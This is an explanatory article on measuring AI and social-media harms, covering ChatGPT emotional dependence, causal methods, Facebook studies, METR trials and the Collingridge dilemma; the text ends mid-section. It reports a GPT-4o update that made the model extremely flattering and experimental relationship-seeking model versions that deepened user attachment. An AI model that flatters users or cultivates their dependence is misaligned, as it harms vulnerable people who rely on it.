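# Estimating the harms of AI before release and measuring them afterwards

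## What it means to estimate harm before or after release

Some harms of artificial intelligence build up slowly. Readers may lose trust in news photographs over several years, and a lonely person may come to depend on a chatbot after months of daily talk. An ex-ante estimate is a prediction of how likely or how large such a harm will be, made before the developer releases the system or before many people use it. A retrospective evaluation is a study, after release, of the effects the system has had. Researchers have little evidence for an ex-ante estimate, but they can make it while the system is still easy to change. A retrospective evaluation can draw on evidence from real users, though it may come after developers have already made important decisions about the system.

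### One harm at three moments

Emotional dependence on ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI launched in November 2022, is a good example because some evidence exists from each stage. Much of that evidence concerns GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in May 2024.

A model in training has no public users, so nobody can observe dependence on it directly, but developers can read its answers and watch how testers treat it. Some of the work on social effects behind OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the model's safety document, concentrated on text and images, although users could also speak to GPT-4o. According to Quartz, OpenAI noticed early testers using language that might indicate a bond with the model. One of them told it, "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought these cases looked benign and wanted more study of longer periods of use. The warning was sensible, but it was not an estimate of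 harm because it included no probability or number of people affected.

A limited release would add real users and a few weeks or months of observation. The closest thing to that evidence is a study OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when ChatGPT was already in wide use. OpenAI had never studied its users' attachment before. The New York Times reported in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that the team analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people through a month of daily use. Voice mode made no difference, which surprised the researchers. The people with the worst mental and social outcomes were, on average, those who used ChatGPT most. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have talked to the chatbot more.

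Researchers had far more data on ChatGPT three years after its launch. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analyses 137,154 posts from the main ChatGPT forum on Reddit, written between December 2022 and November 2025. Software sorted the posts into 128 recurring themes, of which the researchers kept 86, and a language model marked which posts belonged to each theme. The researchers tracked each theme's share of posts over time and fitted a line whose slope could change only on the dates of twelve major OpenAI releases. Posts about mental health support from ChatGPT, and about attachment to it, began to rise almost immediately after the release of GPT-4o. The researchers also built a method for monitoring posts in real time. When they ran it on the old posts, it detected the rise by October 2024, about six months before an update that made GPT-4o extremely flattering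 brought its behaviour to public attention.

Dai and colleagues rightly make no formal causal claim. Reddit's users skew young, male, white and educated. People also post what they think is worth posting, so talk of attachment can grow faster or slower than attachment itself. The researchers designed their alarm after the events had happened, so we don't yet know whether it would flag a harm that nobody expects.

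OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of weekly users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. The Decoder, in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, calculated that this is about 1.2 million people, based on roughly 800 million weekly users.

The 0.15% figure is unreliable, as OpenAI itself warned, because any detector of rare cases also flags some people who are fine. For example, suppose 1,500 users in a million are attached in a worrying way, and the detector catches 80% of them, or 1,200. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, that adds about 1,000 more. OpenAI would then report 0.22% instead of the true 0.15%, and nearly half of the flagged users would have been flagged by mistake.

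### The missing comparison

Even a perfect count would not show how many of those 1.2 million people would be in much the same state if ChatGPT did not exist. Some might have been just as isolated, or have fixated on something else. What would have happened to the same people without the system is called the counterfactual. Nobody can observe it, because these people did have the chatbot, so researchers have to estimate it from other people.

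The cleanest way to do so is a randomised trial, an experiment in which chance decides who gets the system. Suppose 2,000 people ask for early access to a new chatbot and a lottery gives it to 1,000 of them. Six months later the researchers count how many in each group no longer see a friend in a normal week:

| Group | People | No longer see friends weekly | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the chatbot | 1,000 | 120 | 12% |
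| No access | 1,000 | 90 | 9% |

The 90 people in the second row serve as an estimate of the counterfactual. The estimated effect is 12% minus 9%, which is 3 percentage points, or 30 extra isolated people per thousand. Someone who looked only at users would have seen 120 isolated people and might have blamed the chatbot for all of them, even though about 90 would have withdrawn anyway.

Chance can still affect the result, because random assignment can put a few more solitary people in one group than in the other. With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.3 to 5.7 points, so the trial barely detects an effect. With 100 people in each group and the same percentages, the interval would be about −5.5 to 11.5 points, and the researchers could not tell a harm from a benefit. Group size matters a good deal for studying slow social harms, which may have only a small effect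 on each of an enormous number of people.

If people chose whether to use the chatbot instead of being assigned by lottery, perhaps 18% of users would end up isolated, against 8% of non-users. That 10-point gap would combine the chatbot's effect with the effect of whatever led lonely people to sign up, and a bigger sample would not separate the two.

In a natural experiment, an outside event such as a phased launch or a ban, rather than a lottery, gives some people access and not others, for reasons unrelated to the outcome. If a licensing delay meant that a company opened its chatbot in one country a year before a similar neighbour, researchers could compare the change in isolation in the two countries over that year. The comparison fails if the company chose the first country because its people were already spending more time alone.

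### Why a capability is not yet a harm

Before release, developers mostly test the model. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and her co-authors explain why this is not enough. They divide evaluation into three layers: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. Each layer adds context that the one before it lacks.

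Their own example is misinformation. A capability test can measure how often a model produces false statements. Whether those statements mislead anyone is a matter of human interaction, because it depends on who is reading and whether the application labels synthetic content. Whether public trust in the media then falls depends on factors such as fact-checking institutions and norms for sharing news. A model that often errs may do less damage than a more accurate one if its readers check its claims and the other model's readers do not.

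Emotional dependence divides the same way. At the capability layer, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduces the Emotional Reliance test set, in which other language models grade whether a chatbot's replies break company policy on unhealthy attachment. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations, OpenAI scored an updated GPT-5 at 97% compliant, against 50% for the previous version. That is a large improvement in the model's replies, but the test includes no lonely users and does not follow anyone from one day to the next. OpenAI also chose the conversations for their difficulty, so the error rates do not describe ordinary use.

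At the human interaction layer, researchers study people. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), they compared versions of a model adjusted to seek or avoid a relationship with the user to different degrees. Their core measure was separation distress, or how sad users felt each week when the conversations ended. Relationship-seeking versions raised every measure of attachment. The effect peaked at moderate settings, and attachment grew even as the conversations became less enjoyable. The researchers were careful not to call this a harm in itself, because novelty also wears off in good human relationships while attachment deepens. Someone has to decide what would make it a harm, such as fewer friends or neglected obligations.

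The systemic layer concerns the effects on families, workplaces and institutions once many people use such systems. Some effects appear only at this layer. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of creative work becoming more alike because everyone draws on the same few models, which no study of a single user would reveal. Other effects are too small to detect in individual conversations but matter because they add up across many of them.

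Researchers can work on all the layers at once, but in practice their work has been uneven. Most of the safety evaluations of generative AI that Weidinger and colleagues gathered, which were those known to them by October 2023, were at the capability layer. Harms to human autonomy, the category closest to emotional dependence, were among the least covered. They partly blamed developers, whose announcements of new models reported mainly capability tests. Their collection is three years old, and they did not claim it was complete. OpenAI's newer test set fills one gap, but at the capability layer, which already had the most work.

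### Evidence that comes too late

In an appendix on the systemic layer, Weidinger and colleagues explain why retrospective work is not enough on its own. Assessments of social impact rely on interviews and observational data, which are records of what happened without any experiment. Causal evidence is hard to get because the processes are complex and take years, and many other things change in the meantime.

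Natural experiments help only partly. Researchers can study only the places and questions for which a suitable shock happened to occur. They must also assume that the shock changed adoption, and that it affected the outcome only through adoption. Researchers can learn little from a chatbot ban if people got round it, or if the same government closed other services that month.

They think timing may be an even bigger problem. Evidence gathered after release arrives too late to guide the development and deployment of the system that did the harm. By then society may face lock-in, where a technology is so embedded that withdrawing or changing it is very difficult. So they want forecasts and experiments to supply some of the evidence earlier.

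Some evidence from after release is experimental rather than observational. A company can introduce a system to randomly chosen offices and compare them with the rest, and they discuss such trials, which partly fills the gap in their argument. Their complaint about weak causal evidence therefore applies to impact assessments but not to everything researchers do after launch. Their complaint about timing is harder to answer, because slow harm has to happen before a trial can measure it.

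The Reddit data came too late to inform the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024, because it was collected from posts made afterwards, but it was in time for later models. OpenAI has added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future releases, and estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut undesired replies in this area by about 80%. A retrospective finding about one model thus became a pre-release test for the next. This works as long as the next model resembles the last and the harm is one that a later model can stop. It does not help users harmed in the meantime, such as someone whose marriage ended.

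Weidinger and colleagues also describe faults in earlier evidence. Results from pilot studies may not hold in other settings, and wide adoption can cancel an effect that a small trial found. Forecasts depend on debatable choices about what to count. Forecasters can match a model's abilities to the tasks in an occupation, but they need further assumptions to predict whether the workers will become more productive or lose their jobs. Policymakers then face the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting on weak evidence and waiting while the harm may be growing.

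### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem for technology in general in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can avoid a technology's harms only if they learn about them while they can still change the technology. Change is easy early on, when people don't yet know what the harms will be. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow," as quoted in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018).

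His example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but could not have foreseen air pollution or the effects of lead in petrol. Decades later everyone could see the damage, but people had already built cities around the car. The law-review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* says the early ignorance arises because new technologies are still changing and their effects become evident only as people deploy them widely and build them into social and economic life.

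Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains that Collingridge thought efforts to forecast better were doomed, because decision-makers cannot even list the possible futures, let alone put probabilities on them. Collingridge instead recommended decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and can undo it at little expense. Genus and Stirling add that he wanted society to keep several technical options open and to manage how deeply any one of them becomes entrenched. They complain that later writers cite the dilemma constantly but engage much less with the rest of his work.

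Croy found a problem with the remedy. Keeping a decision correctable costs money, both for monitoring and for slower or less efficient designs. How much a developer should spend depends on how bad the mistakes are likely to be, which Collingridge had said could not be known. If nobody in 1908 could foresee smog, nobody could have said how much to spend on watching for it. Croy's answer was that prediction is a matter of degree. Forecasters in 1990 had a similar technology to learn from, so they could say much more about the electric car than forecasters in 1908 could about the car.

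GPT-4o looks more like the electric car. By October 2023, Weidinger and colleagues could already cite studies of people's attachment to AI companions, and OpenAI's own testers showed hints of the same attachment, but nobody had an estimate of how large the problem would be.

The difficulty of control, the other half of the dilemma, also varied. OpenAI withdrew the extremely flattering update of April 2025, but retiring the whole model was harder. Fortune (2026) described users in revolt over the plan to switch off GPT-4o in February 2026, after earlier protests had saved it once. Only 0.1% of users, perhaps 100,000 people, still relied on it daily, and OpenAI was determined to go ahead. Control was still possible, but some of the people whose attachment had caused the concern were now resisting the model's retirement.

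Technology assessment, which began in the United States in the 1960s, is the practice of studying a new technology's likely effects on society early enough to inform public decisions about it. Several European parliaments have offices for this work. Practitioners treat Collingridge's dilemma as a basic problem of their field.

More than 100 people from 13 countries, including academics, developers and government officials, met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on research priorities for AI safety. In the consensus report that followed in July, they described the science of evaluating AI's effects on society as emerging. They considered these effects fundamentally hard to characterise with high confidence, because they are diffuse and run through whole social systems, and thought current research greatly neglected the task. They cited the Reddit analysis as an example of useful early evidence.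 For mental health, they called for real-world trials as well as monitoring, with developers widening access step by step, as drug companies do.

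## Why causal effects are hard to establish after release

Researchers have been measuring the slow harms of social media for much longer than those of chatbots. Since Facebook launched in February 2004, they have studied its effects with surveys, natural experiments and randomised trials. They have learned a good deal, but their findings usually came years late and often described a version of Facebook that no longer existed. Most of the obstacles they met are not unique to social media, and some already affect studies of AI.

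### People choose whether to use a product

*Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) gives two examples of why a plain comparison of Facebook users with non-users can mislead. Students who are already depressed may spend more time on Facebook, and a student whose relationship has just ended may have both a low mood and more free evenings to spend online. Statisticians call this problem confounding, and it also arises when lonely people sign up for a chatbot.

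Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, such as age or income, but not for those they have not measured, such as a break-up. Following the same people before and after they sign up doesn't solve the problem, because they may do so at a turning point, such as a move to a new city.

Braghieri and colleagues therefore looked for students who could not join Facebook even if they wanted to. Before Facebook opened to the general public in September 2006, it admitted American colleges gradually, and students needed an email address from an admitted college to join. The company did this because its servers could not take everyone at once, and because it wanted to seem exclusive and to make sure that new users would already know each other offline.

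### Comparing changes instead of levels

Facebook did not pick colleges at random. It started at Harvard and generally admitted more selective colleges earlier, and students at the early colleges already had worse mental health. Difference-in-differences is a method for such cases. It compares how much the outcome changed in each group, so a gap that existed from the start drops out. Here is an invented example with two colleges and the share of students who are depressed:

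| College | First survey | Second survey | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got Facebook between the surveys | 28% | 33% | +5 points |
| Still waiting at the second survey | 23% | 26% | +3 points |

In the second survey the college with Facebook scores 7 points worse than the waiting college, but it already scored 5 points worse in the first. Between the surveys its score worsened by 5 points, and the waiting college's worsened by 3. Assuming the college with Facebook would have worsened by the same 3 points without it, the estimated effect of Facebook is 2 points.

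This works only under the parallel-trends assumption, which holds that without Facebook the outcome would have changed by the same amount in both groups. If $Y(0)$ is the outcome a college would have had without Facebook, the assumption is

$$E[Y_{\text{2nd}}(0) - Y_{\text{1st}}(0) \mid \text{got Facebook}] = E[Y_{\text{2nd}}(0) - Y_{\text{1st}}(0) \mid \text{still waiting}]$$

Nobody can check this directly, because the first college did have Facebook by the second survey. If its students were also facing a worse job market, depression there might have risen by 4 points even without Facebook. The true effect would then be 1 point, and the method's estimate would be twice that.

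With hundreds of colleges and many surveys, Braghieri and colleagues make all these comparisons at once by fitting an equation:

$$Y_{icgt} = \alpha_g + \delta_t + \beta \times \text{Facebook}_{gt} + X_i\gamma + X_c\psi + \varepsilon_{icgt}$$

$Y_{icgt}$ is the score for poor mental health of student $i$ at college $c$ in survey $t$, and $g$ is the group of colleges that got Facebook in the same semester. The constant $\alpha_g$ accounts for lasting differences between those groups, and $\delta_t$ accounts for anything that affected all students at the time of a survey, such as a recession. $\text{Facebook}_{gt}$ is 1 if the college had access by then and 0 otherwise. The $X$ terms adjust for characteristics of the student and the college, such as the student's age and sex, and $\varepsilon$ is the unexplained remainder. The regression is meant to estimate $\beta$, the change in the mental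 health score that came with Facebook.

They had the dates when Facebook launched at 775 colleges. They worked out 675 of these dates from archived copies of Facebook's front page, which used to list the colleges it had admitted. Their mental health data came from a national survey of college students, with more than 430,000 responses between spring 2000 and spring 2008.

Facebook's arrival raised the index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, a unit based on how much students normally differ from one another. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.15. Braghieri and colleagues translate the central estimate into a 2-percentage-point rise in the share of students with depression, from a base of 25%. The effect is about a fifth of the one that earlier research found for losing a job.

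The result depends on parallel trends, and the researchers tested this assumption in several ways. Mental health at the early and late colleges moved similarly in the semesters before Facebook arrived. When they allowed each group of colleges its own steady trend, the estimate fell only slightly, to 0.077. They also compared students at the same college in the same survey who had started college in different years and so had had Facebook for different lengths of time. This comparison doesn't require parallel trends across colleges, and it also pointed to harm. These tests don't rule out another event that reached each college in the same semester as Facebook, but it is hard to think of one.

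The American Economic Review published the study in November 2022, more than 18 years after Facebook's launch and 16 years after it opened to everyone. By 2021, 4.3 billion people had a social media account. Somebody could have run a simpler version of the analysis more than a decade earlier, since the last survey in the study dates from spring 2008, but even that would have been too late to influence the original launch.

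The estimate is also for the Facebook of 2004 to 2006, which lacked features such as news pages. Braghieri and colleagues calculate that Facebook could explain about 24% of the rise in severe depression among students between 2000 and 2019. They assume that students kept using it about as much, that its effects stayed the same as the product changed, and that harm does not build up with use. They warn that these are strong assumptions, and their results cast doubt on the last one, because harm seemed to grow with exposure. The estimate for the campus launch is much more reliable than the one for later years.

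### The comparison group disappears

By the end of 2005 most American colleges had Facebook. From then on, Braghieri and colleagues could compare colleges that had just gotten Facebook only with colleges that already had it, and this comparison can understate the harm. If students' mental health keeps getting worse for several semesters after Facebook arrives, it is still declining at a college that got Facebook a year earlier. Using that college to show what would have happened without Facebook subtracts some of Facebook's effect from the estimate.

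Newer statistical methods avoid this by leaving out comparisons with colleges that already had access. But they can only estimate effects for two semesters after the launch, because after that no colleges without access are left to compare against. The comparison between students at the same college covers up to two and a half years of exposure, whereas many people have now used social media for a decade or more. When a company releases an AI product to the whole public on one day, researchers have no comparison group without access from the start.

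A randomised trial can create a comparison group where none exists, as long as people agree to join. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, found that people are increasingly declining to take part.

METR's first trial of AI coding tools ran from February to June 2025. Fortune reported that 16 experienced developers took part. They listed real tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each of the 246 tasks. One participant, who wrote about the trial on domenic.me, did his tasks on a project that aims to recreate most of a web browser's engine.

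The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, while outside economists had forecast 39% and machine-learning experts 38%. Tasks instead took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, yet afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. The experts' forecasts and the developers' own estimates before and after the trial were all wrong about the direction of the effect, which only the randomised comparison revealed. The trial was small, though, and the confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer.

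METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, working on more than 800 tasks. This time tasks seemed to go faster with AI:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

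METR considers the later figures unreliable. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and those who expected AI to help them most were probably the most likely to refuse. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it.

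Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts three of them to one hour each and makes no difference to the other seven, so it saves her 27 hours out of 100. If she keeps those three tasks out of the trial, it will measure no saving.

One developer finished none of the tasks he was assigned to do without AI. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they could not say how long a task had taken. METR thinks its results probably understate how much AI speeds these developers up, but it can't say by how much.

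Each of METR's options for a new design has a drawback. Shorter, better-paid trials could persuade more people to accept working without AI, but would not show what happens over months. Fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing which tasks to submit, but might not resemble their real work. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would prevent them from holding back particular tasks, but even more developers might refuse to join, and the trial would need more people to detect the same effect.

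METR measured speed rather than harm. A trial of whether AI weakens programmers' skills would need people willing to work without AI for much longer, and they would probably be harder to find.

### Effects on people who do not use the product

A randomised trial normally assumes that what happens to one participant does not affect another. Social products often break this assumption. During the 2010 US congressional election, researchers randomised which of 61 million Facebook users received a message encouraging them to vote. *Social influence and political mobilization* reports that about 60,000 more people voted because they received the message, and another 280,000 because their friends had received it.

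A spillover is an effect of one person's use of a product on people who don't use it. A similar problem arose in a Facebook trial of a message that increased voting, because people who got the message influenced friends who did not. Some of those friends were in the comparison group and voted more as well, so simply comparing the two groups would have missed much of the effect. The researchers detected the effect on friends by also comparing the friends of people who got the message with the friends of people who did not. This required Facebook's record of who was friends with whom and public voting records for 6 million of the users, and researchers rarely have both.

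Some effects appear only when so many people use a product that prices, jobs or norms change, and others disappear at that point. These are called equilibrium effects, and a small trial can't detect them. Suppose a trial gives 100 job applicants an AI tool that improves their covering letters, and they get more interviews than other applicants. If every applicant had the tool, employers might hold the same number of interviews as before, and the advantage would vanish. The trial's result would be correct for those 100 applicants but would not hold if the whole country used the tool.

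When the harm is social, a trial that removes a few people from a network measures something different from the effect of introducing the network. If researchers pay one student to leave Facebook, she may miss parties that her friends organise there. At a college without Facebook, not using it wouldn't make her miss any parties.

Braghieri and colleagues avoid much of this problem by comparing whole colleges, so their estimate includes students who never joined Facebook but whose friends did. About 85% of students had accounts. If only the other 15% had been harmed, the effect on each of them would have had to be about 0.57 standard deviations, which Braghieri and colleagues consider implausibly large. They also found that Facebook's arrival raised severe depression by 0.07 standard deviations, close to the 0.09 by which depression fell when earlier researchers paid people to leave Facebook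 for a month. This similarity would fit with most of the harm coming from people's own use, but the two studies differ in so many ways that it may be a coincidence.

Comparing colleges cannot detect effects that Facebook had on students at all of them alike. If Facebook had changed how newspapers across the country covered young people, for example, students at the waiting colleges would have felt the change as well. It would be included in $\delta_t$, the things that affected everyone, and left out of the estimated effect of Facebook. The same would happen with an AI system that lowered trust in the news even among people who had never used it.

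### Rare harms need enormous groups

Some of the worst outcomes are rare, so even a large increase is hard to detect. Suppose a harm normally affects 14 people per 100,000 each year, close to the US suicide rate, and a product raises this by 10%, to 15.4. If everyone in a country of 300 million used the product, it would cause about 4,200 extra cases a year.

Before a trial, researchers work out how many people they need to have a good chance of detecting such an effect. By convention they ask for 80% power, meaning that the trial would detect a real effect of this size four times out of five. They also set significance at 5%, so that if there is no effect the trial wrongly reports one only once in twenty times. For two equal groups, the number of people in each is approximately

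$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ is the risk without the product and $p_2$ the risk with it. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With $p_1 = 0.00014$ and $p_2 = 0.000154$,

$$n \approx \frac{7.85 \times 0.000294}{(0.000014)^2} \approx 11.8 \text{ million}$$

The trial therefore needs about 12 million people in each group for a year. We would then expect 1,680 cases in the group without the product and 1,848 in the group with it, a difference of 168. Chance typically moves that difference by about 59 in either direction, so the trial would usually detect it. With one million people in each group, the expected difference would be 14 cases, and chance would typically move it by about 17.

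Even 12 million is an optimistic estimate, because it holds only if everyone in the first group uses the product and nobody in the second does. If only half of the first group uses it, the group's average increase drops to 5%, and the trial needs about 46 million people per group.

Researchers could instead follow people for longer. Over ten years, about ten times as many cases would occur, so roughly 1.2 million people per group would be enough. But the comparison group would have to go without the product for a decade, and METR struggled to find developers willing to do even single tasks without AI.

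Changes in common outcomes are far easier to detect. A trial that assigned people individually would need only about 7,500 in each group to detect a rise in depression from 25% to 27%. This is a good reason to measure loneliness or depressed mood, and not only the worst outcomes. Someone then has to judge what a rise in depressed mood implies about the rare outcomes, which the trial has not measured.

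### The product changes during the study

In 2020 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics on experiments around the US presidential election. The researchers published the first results in July 2023, two and a half years after the experiments ended.

In one trial, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced people's usual algorithmically ranked feeds with feeds that showed the newest posts first. People then spent much less time on the platforms. They also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil language on Facebook. Their political attitudes did not detectably change. In another trial, of about 23,000 Facebook users, researchers removed reshared posts from some users' feeds (Princeton School of Public and International Affairs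 [SPIA], 2023). Those users saw much less political news, and again their attitudes did not detectably change.

A third team, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), reduced the share of posts people saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Their paper, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, followed 23,377 people from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Such posts fell from about 54% of what people saw to 36%. The team found no measurable change on eight measures of political attitudes, including hostility to the other party and belief in false claims, and could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more in either direction. That limit would not rule out an effect of 0.085, the size of the mental health effect at American colleges. The trial was far more sensitive on some measures, and could have detected an effect of about 0.02 on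 hostility.

These results are strong evidence about three months of change among people who already used Facebook, but Nyhan and colleagues say their design could not capture the effects of earlier use or effects that accumulate over years. For ethical reasons they reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it, and they point out that increasing it might still polarise people even if reducing it does not make them less polarised. The trial also changed the feeds of only a few thousand of the 231 million people in the United States who used Facebook each month. This gave politicians and publishers no reason to change what they posted, so the trial could not detect equilibrium effects.

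A later experiment on X, formerly Twitter, suggests that a study can miss effects an algorithm had before the study began. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2023 experiment, in which 4,965 users were paid to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions on policy and current events, but people who switched the algorithm off did not move back.

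The likely reason is that X's algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing after it was switched off. An experiment that only switches an algorithm off, like the 2020 one on Facebook and Instagram, could therefore find no effect even if the algorithm had already changed people's views. But X users had chosen their original feed themselves, so those who started with the algorithm may have differed from those who started without it in ways the researchers could not measure. X's effects may also differ from those of Facebook and Instagram. Switching X's algorithm on or off had no detectable effect on party loyalty or hostility between parties, which agrees with the 2020 results.

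The biggest dispute about the 2020 experiments is over what the comparison group was seeing. Guess and colleagues found that people with Facebook's algorithmic feed saw 40.9% less untrustworthy content than people with the chronological one. Around the election, however, Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to Facebook's feed, partly to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected that Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. Using a different Meta dataset, they found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election. They argue that much of the algorithm's apparent advantage may have come from temporary measures.

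For every 100 untrustworthy posts in the chronological feed, there were 59 in the algorithmic one, or 41% fewer. If the emergency changes had cut the algorithmic feed's number by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been about 78 without them, or 22% fewer than in the chronological feed. This rough correction is probably too large, because the fall began on 3 November and so covers only about seven of the experiment's thirteen weeks. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently, and Bagchi and colleagues accept that a surge of election misinformation may have affected their estimate.

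Jackson (2024) reports in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* that Guess and colleagues stood by their process and results. They pointed to their earlier warning that their findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. They had also written in their original paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results.

Users were assigned to feeds at random, so the experiment fairly compares a chronological feed with the feed Facebook ran that autumn. It is much weaker evidence about the feed Facebook runs in an ordinary year, which is what most readers want to know about. Jackson had helped write a leaked congressional memo that describes 12 of the 63 measures. One of those 12 pushed down posts containing phrases about voter fraud, and Facebook dropped it on 30 November, while the experiment was still running. The comparison feed may therefore have changed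 more than once.

AI developers also update their models while people are using them. Anyone running a trial of ChatGPT during the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o more flattering would have been testing two different products.

### Companies hold the data

Guess and colleagues registered their analysis plan before they started, so they could not quietly change it to get a better result. Bagchi and colleagues point out that platforms don't have to register changes to their algorithms. A company that knew researchers were studying it could alter its product to look better. Bagchi and colleagues don't claim that Meta did this, but outsiders would struggle to find out whether a company had.

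According to Nyhan and colleagues, the academics in the 2020 project took no money from Meta and had final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication. But Meta decided whether the project would happen, and the project's independent ombudsman called the arrangement "independence by permission." Jackson notes that there was no such partnership for the 2024 election, and that Meta had made its platforms harder for academics to study. Bagchi and colleagues add that Meta had not updated the data they used since 2022, and that X and Reddit had also become less open.

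Gauthier and colleagues ran their study without X's help, which limited the data they could collect. For most participants, they had to rely on self-reports of whether people had kept to their assigned feed, and about 85% said they had. Only 599 people ran the software that recorded their feeds at the end of the study. The sample was also too small to show reliably whether the effect differed between groups of users.

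Outside researchers studying chatbots are in a similar position. They can collect public Reddit posts about ChatGPT, but OpenAI holds the conversations and produced the estimate that 0.15% of users are attached to ChatGPT. To study a rare harm, researchers would also need to link people's use to health records, as the voting researchers linked Facebook accounts to voting records. A company can't do that alone because it doesn't hold the health records.

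### What later evidence does well

Research done after release can correct beliefs that almost everyone holds. METR's first trial corrected one about AI coding tools within months. The 2020 experiments took longer to correct the belief that Facebook's echo chambers were a major cause of political hostility. They left open whether years of use had some effect, but they make it hard to believe that a few months of a less one-sided feed would bring Americans much closer together.

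Researchers can also repeat a trial until a small effect becomes clear. Several teams have asked randomly chosen people to deactivate their Facebook accounts and then measured their well-being. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* adds a trial from the 2022 French presidential election and combines the results. On average, deactivating Facebook raised well-being by 0.05 standard deviations. A single trial would need more than 6,000 people in each group to detect an effect that small. Repeated trials do not always settle a question, though. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* describes the results of experiments on social media and false political beliefs as mixed.

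After release, researchers can study real users to find out who suffers and why, which is hard to guess in advance. Braghieri and colleagues found that Facebook had larger effects on students who lived off campus, came from poorer families or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority. Facebook also changed how much students thought their peers drank. Both findings suggest that the harm came from unfavourable comparisons with other people's social lives. The researchers found no significant evidence that it came from disruptive internet use. Designers of later products can test for such comparisons before release.

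Evidence from after release can also point to remedies. If Bagchi and colleagues are right, Meta's emergency changes show that a platform can reduce the spread of untrustworthy news. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives older examples from Britain, where pedestrian accidents and smoking both rose for years and then fell. Speed limits and road-safety campaigns helped reduce pedestrian deaths long after cars had become common.

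## Whether to delay adoption until harms are known

If good evidence about a technology's harms arrives years after its release, one response is to slow the release down. In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and executives asked AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. One of them was Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, saw no discernible pause (*The Right Way to Regulate AI*, 2024). He and Acemoglu have each published a mathematical model of when waiting makes sense. Their conclusions differ mainly because they make different assumptions about how people find out about harms.

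### A model of cautious adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (a 2023 working paper, published in an economics journal in 2024), Acemoglu and Lensman model an economy with many sectors, each of which uses an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to be dangerous, a "disaster" arrives at some unknown date, and from then on the technology does more harm than good in every sector that uses it. The disaster need not be sudden or deadly. Their examples include mass unemployment and disinformation that harms democracy. Sectors then switch back to the old technology if they can, but some can't.

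Nobody knows at the start whether the technology is dangerous. Let $\mu$ be the probability that it is, and let $\lambda$ be the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if it is coming at all. As quiet time passes, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, lowers $\mu$:

$$\frac{d\mu}{dt} = -\lambda\mu(1-\mu)$$

Suppose that 10 of 100 new technologies are dangerous, and that a tenth of the dangerous ones cause a disaster each year. After one year, one has caused a disaster. Of the other 99, 9 are dangerous, so the probability that any given one is dangerous has fallen from 10% to about 9.1%. At this rate, it reaches 5% after about 7.5 years without a disaster.

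Acemoglu and Lensman then ask which sectors should adopt the technology now, if the aim is to do the most good for society as a whole. The answer is every sector whose potential damage is below a threshold $L$:

$$L = \alpha + (\rho - g_N)\left[\frac{\alpha - e^{-q}}{\mu\lambda\eta} - \frac{e^{-q}}{\rho - g_O}\right]$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $L$ is the highest yearly damage at which a sector should adopt, as a multiple of the new technology's quality.
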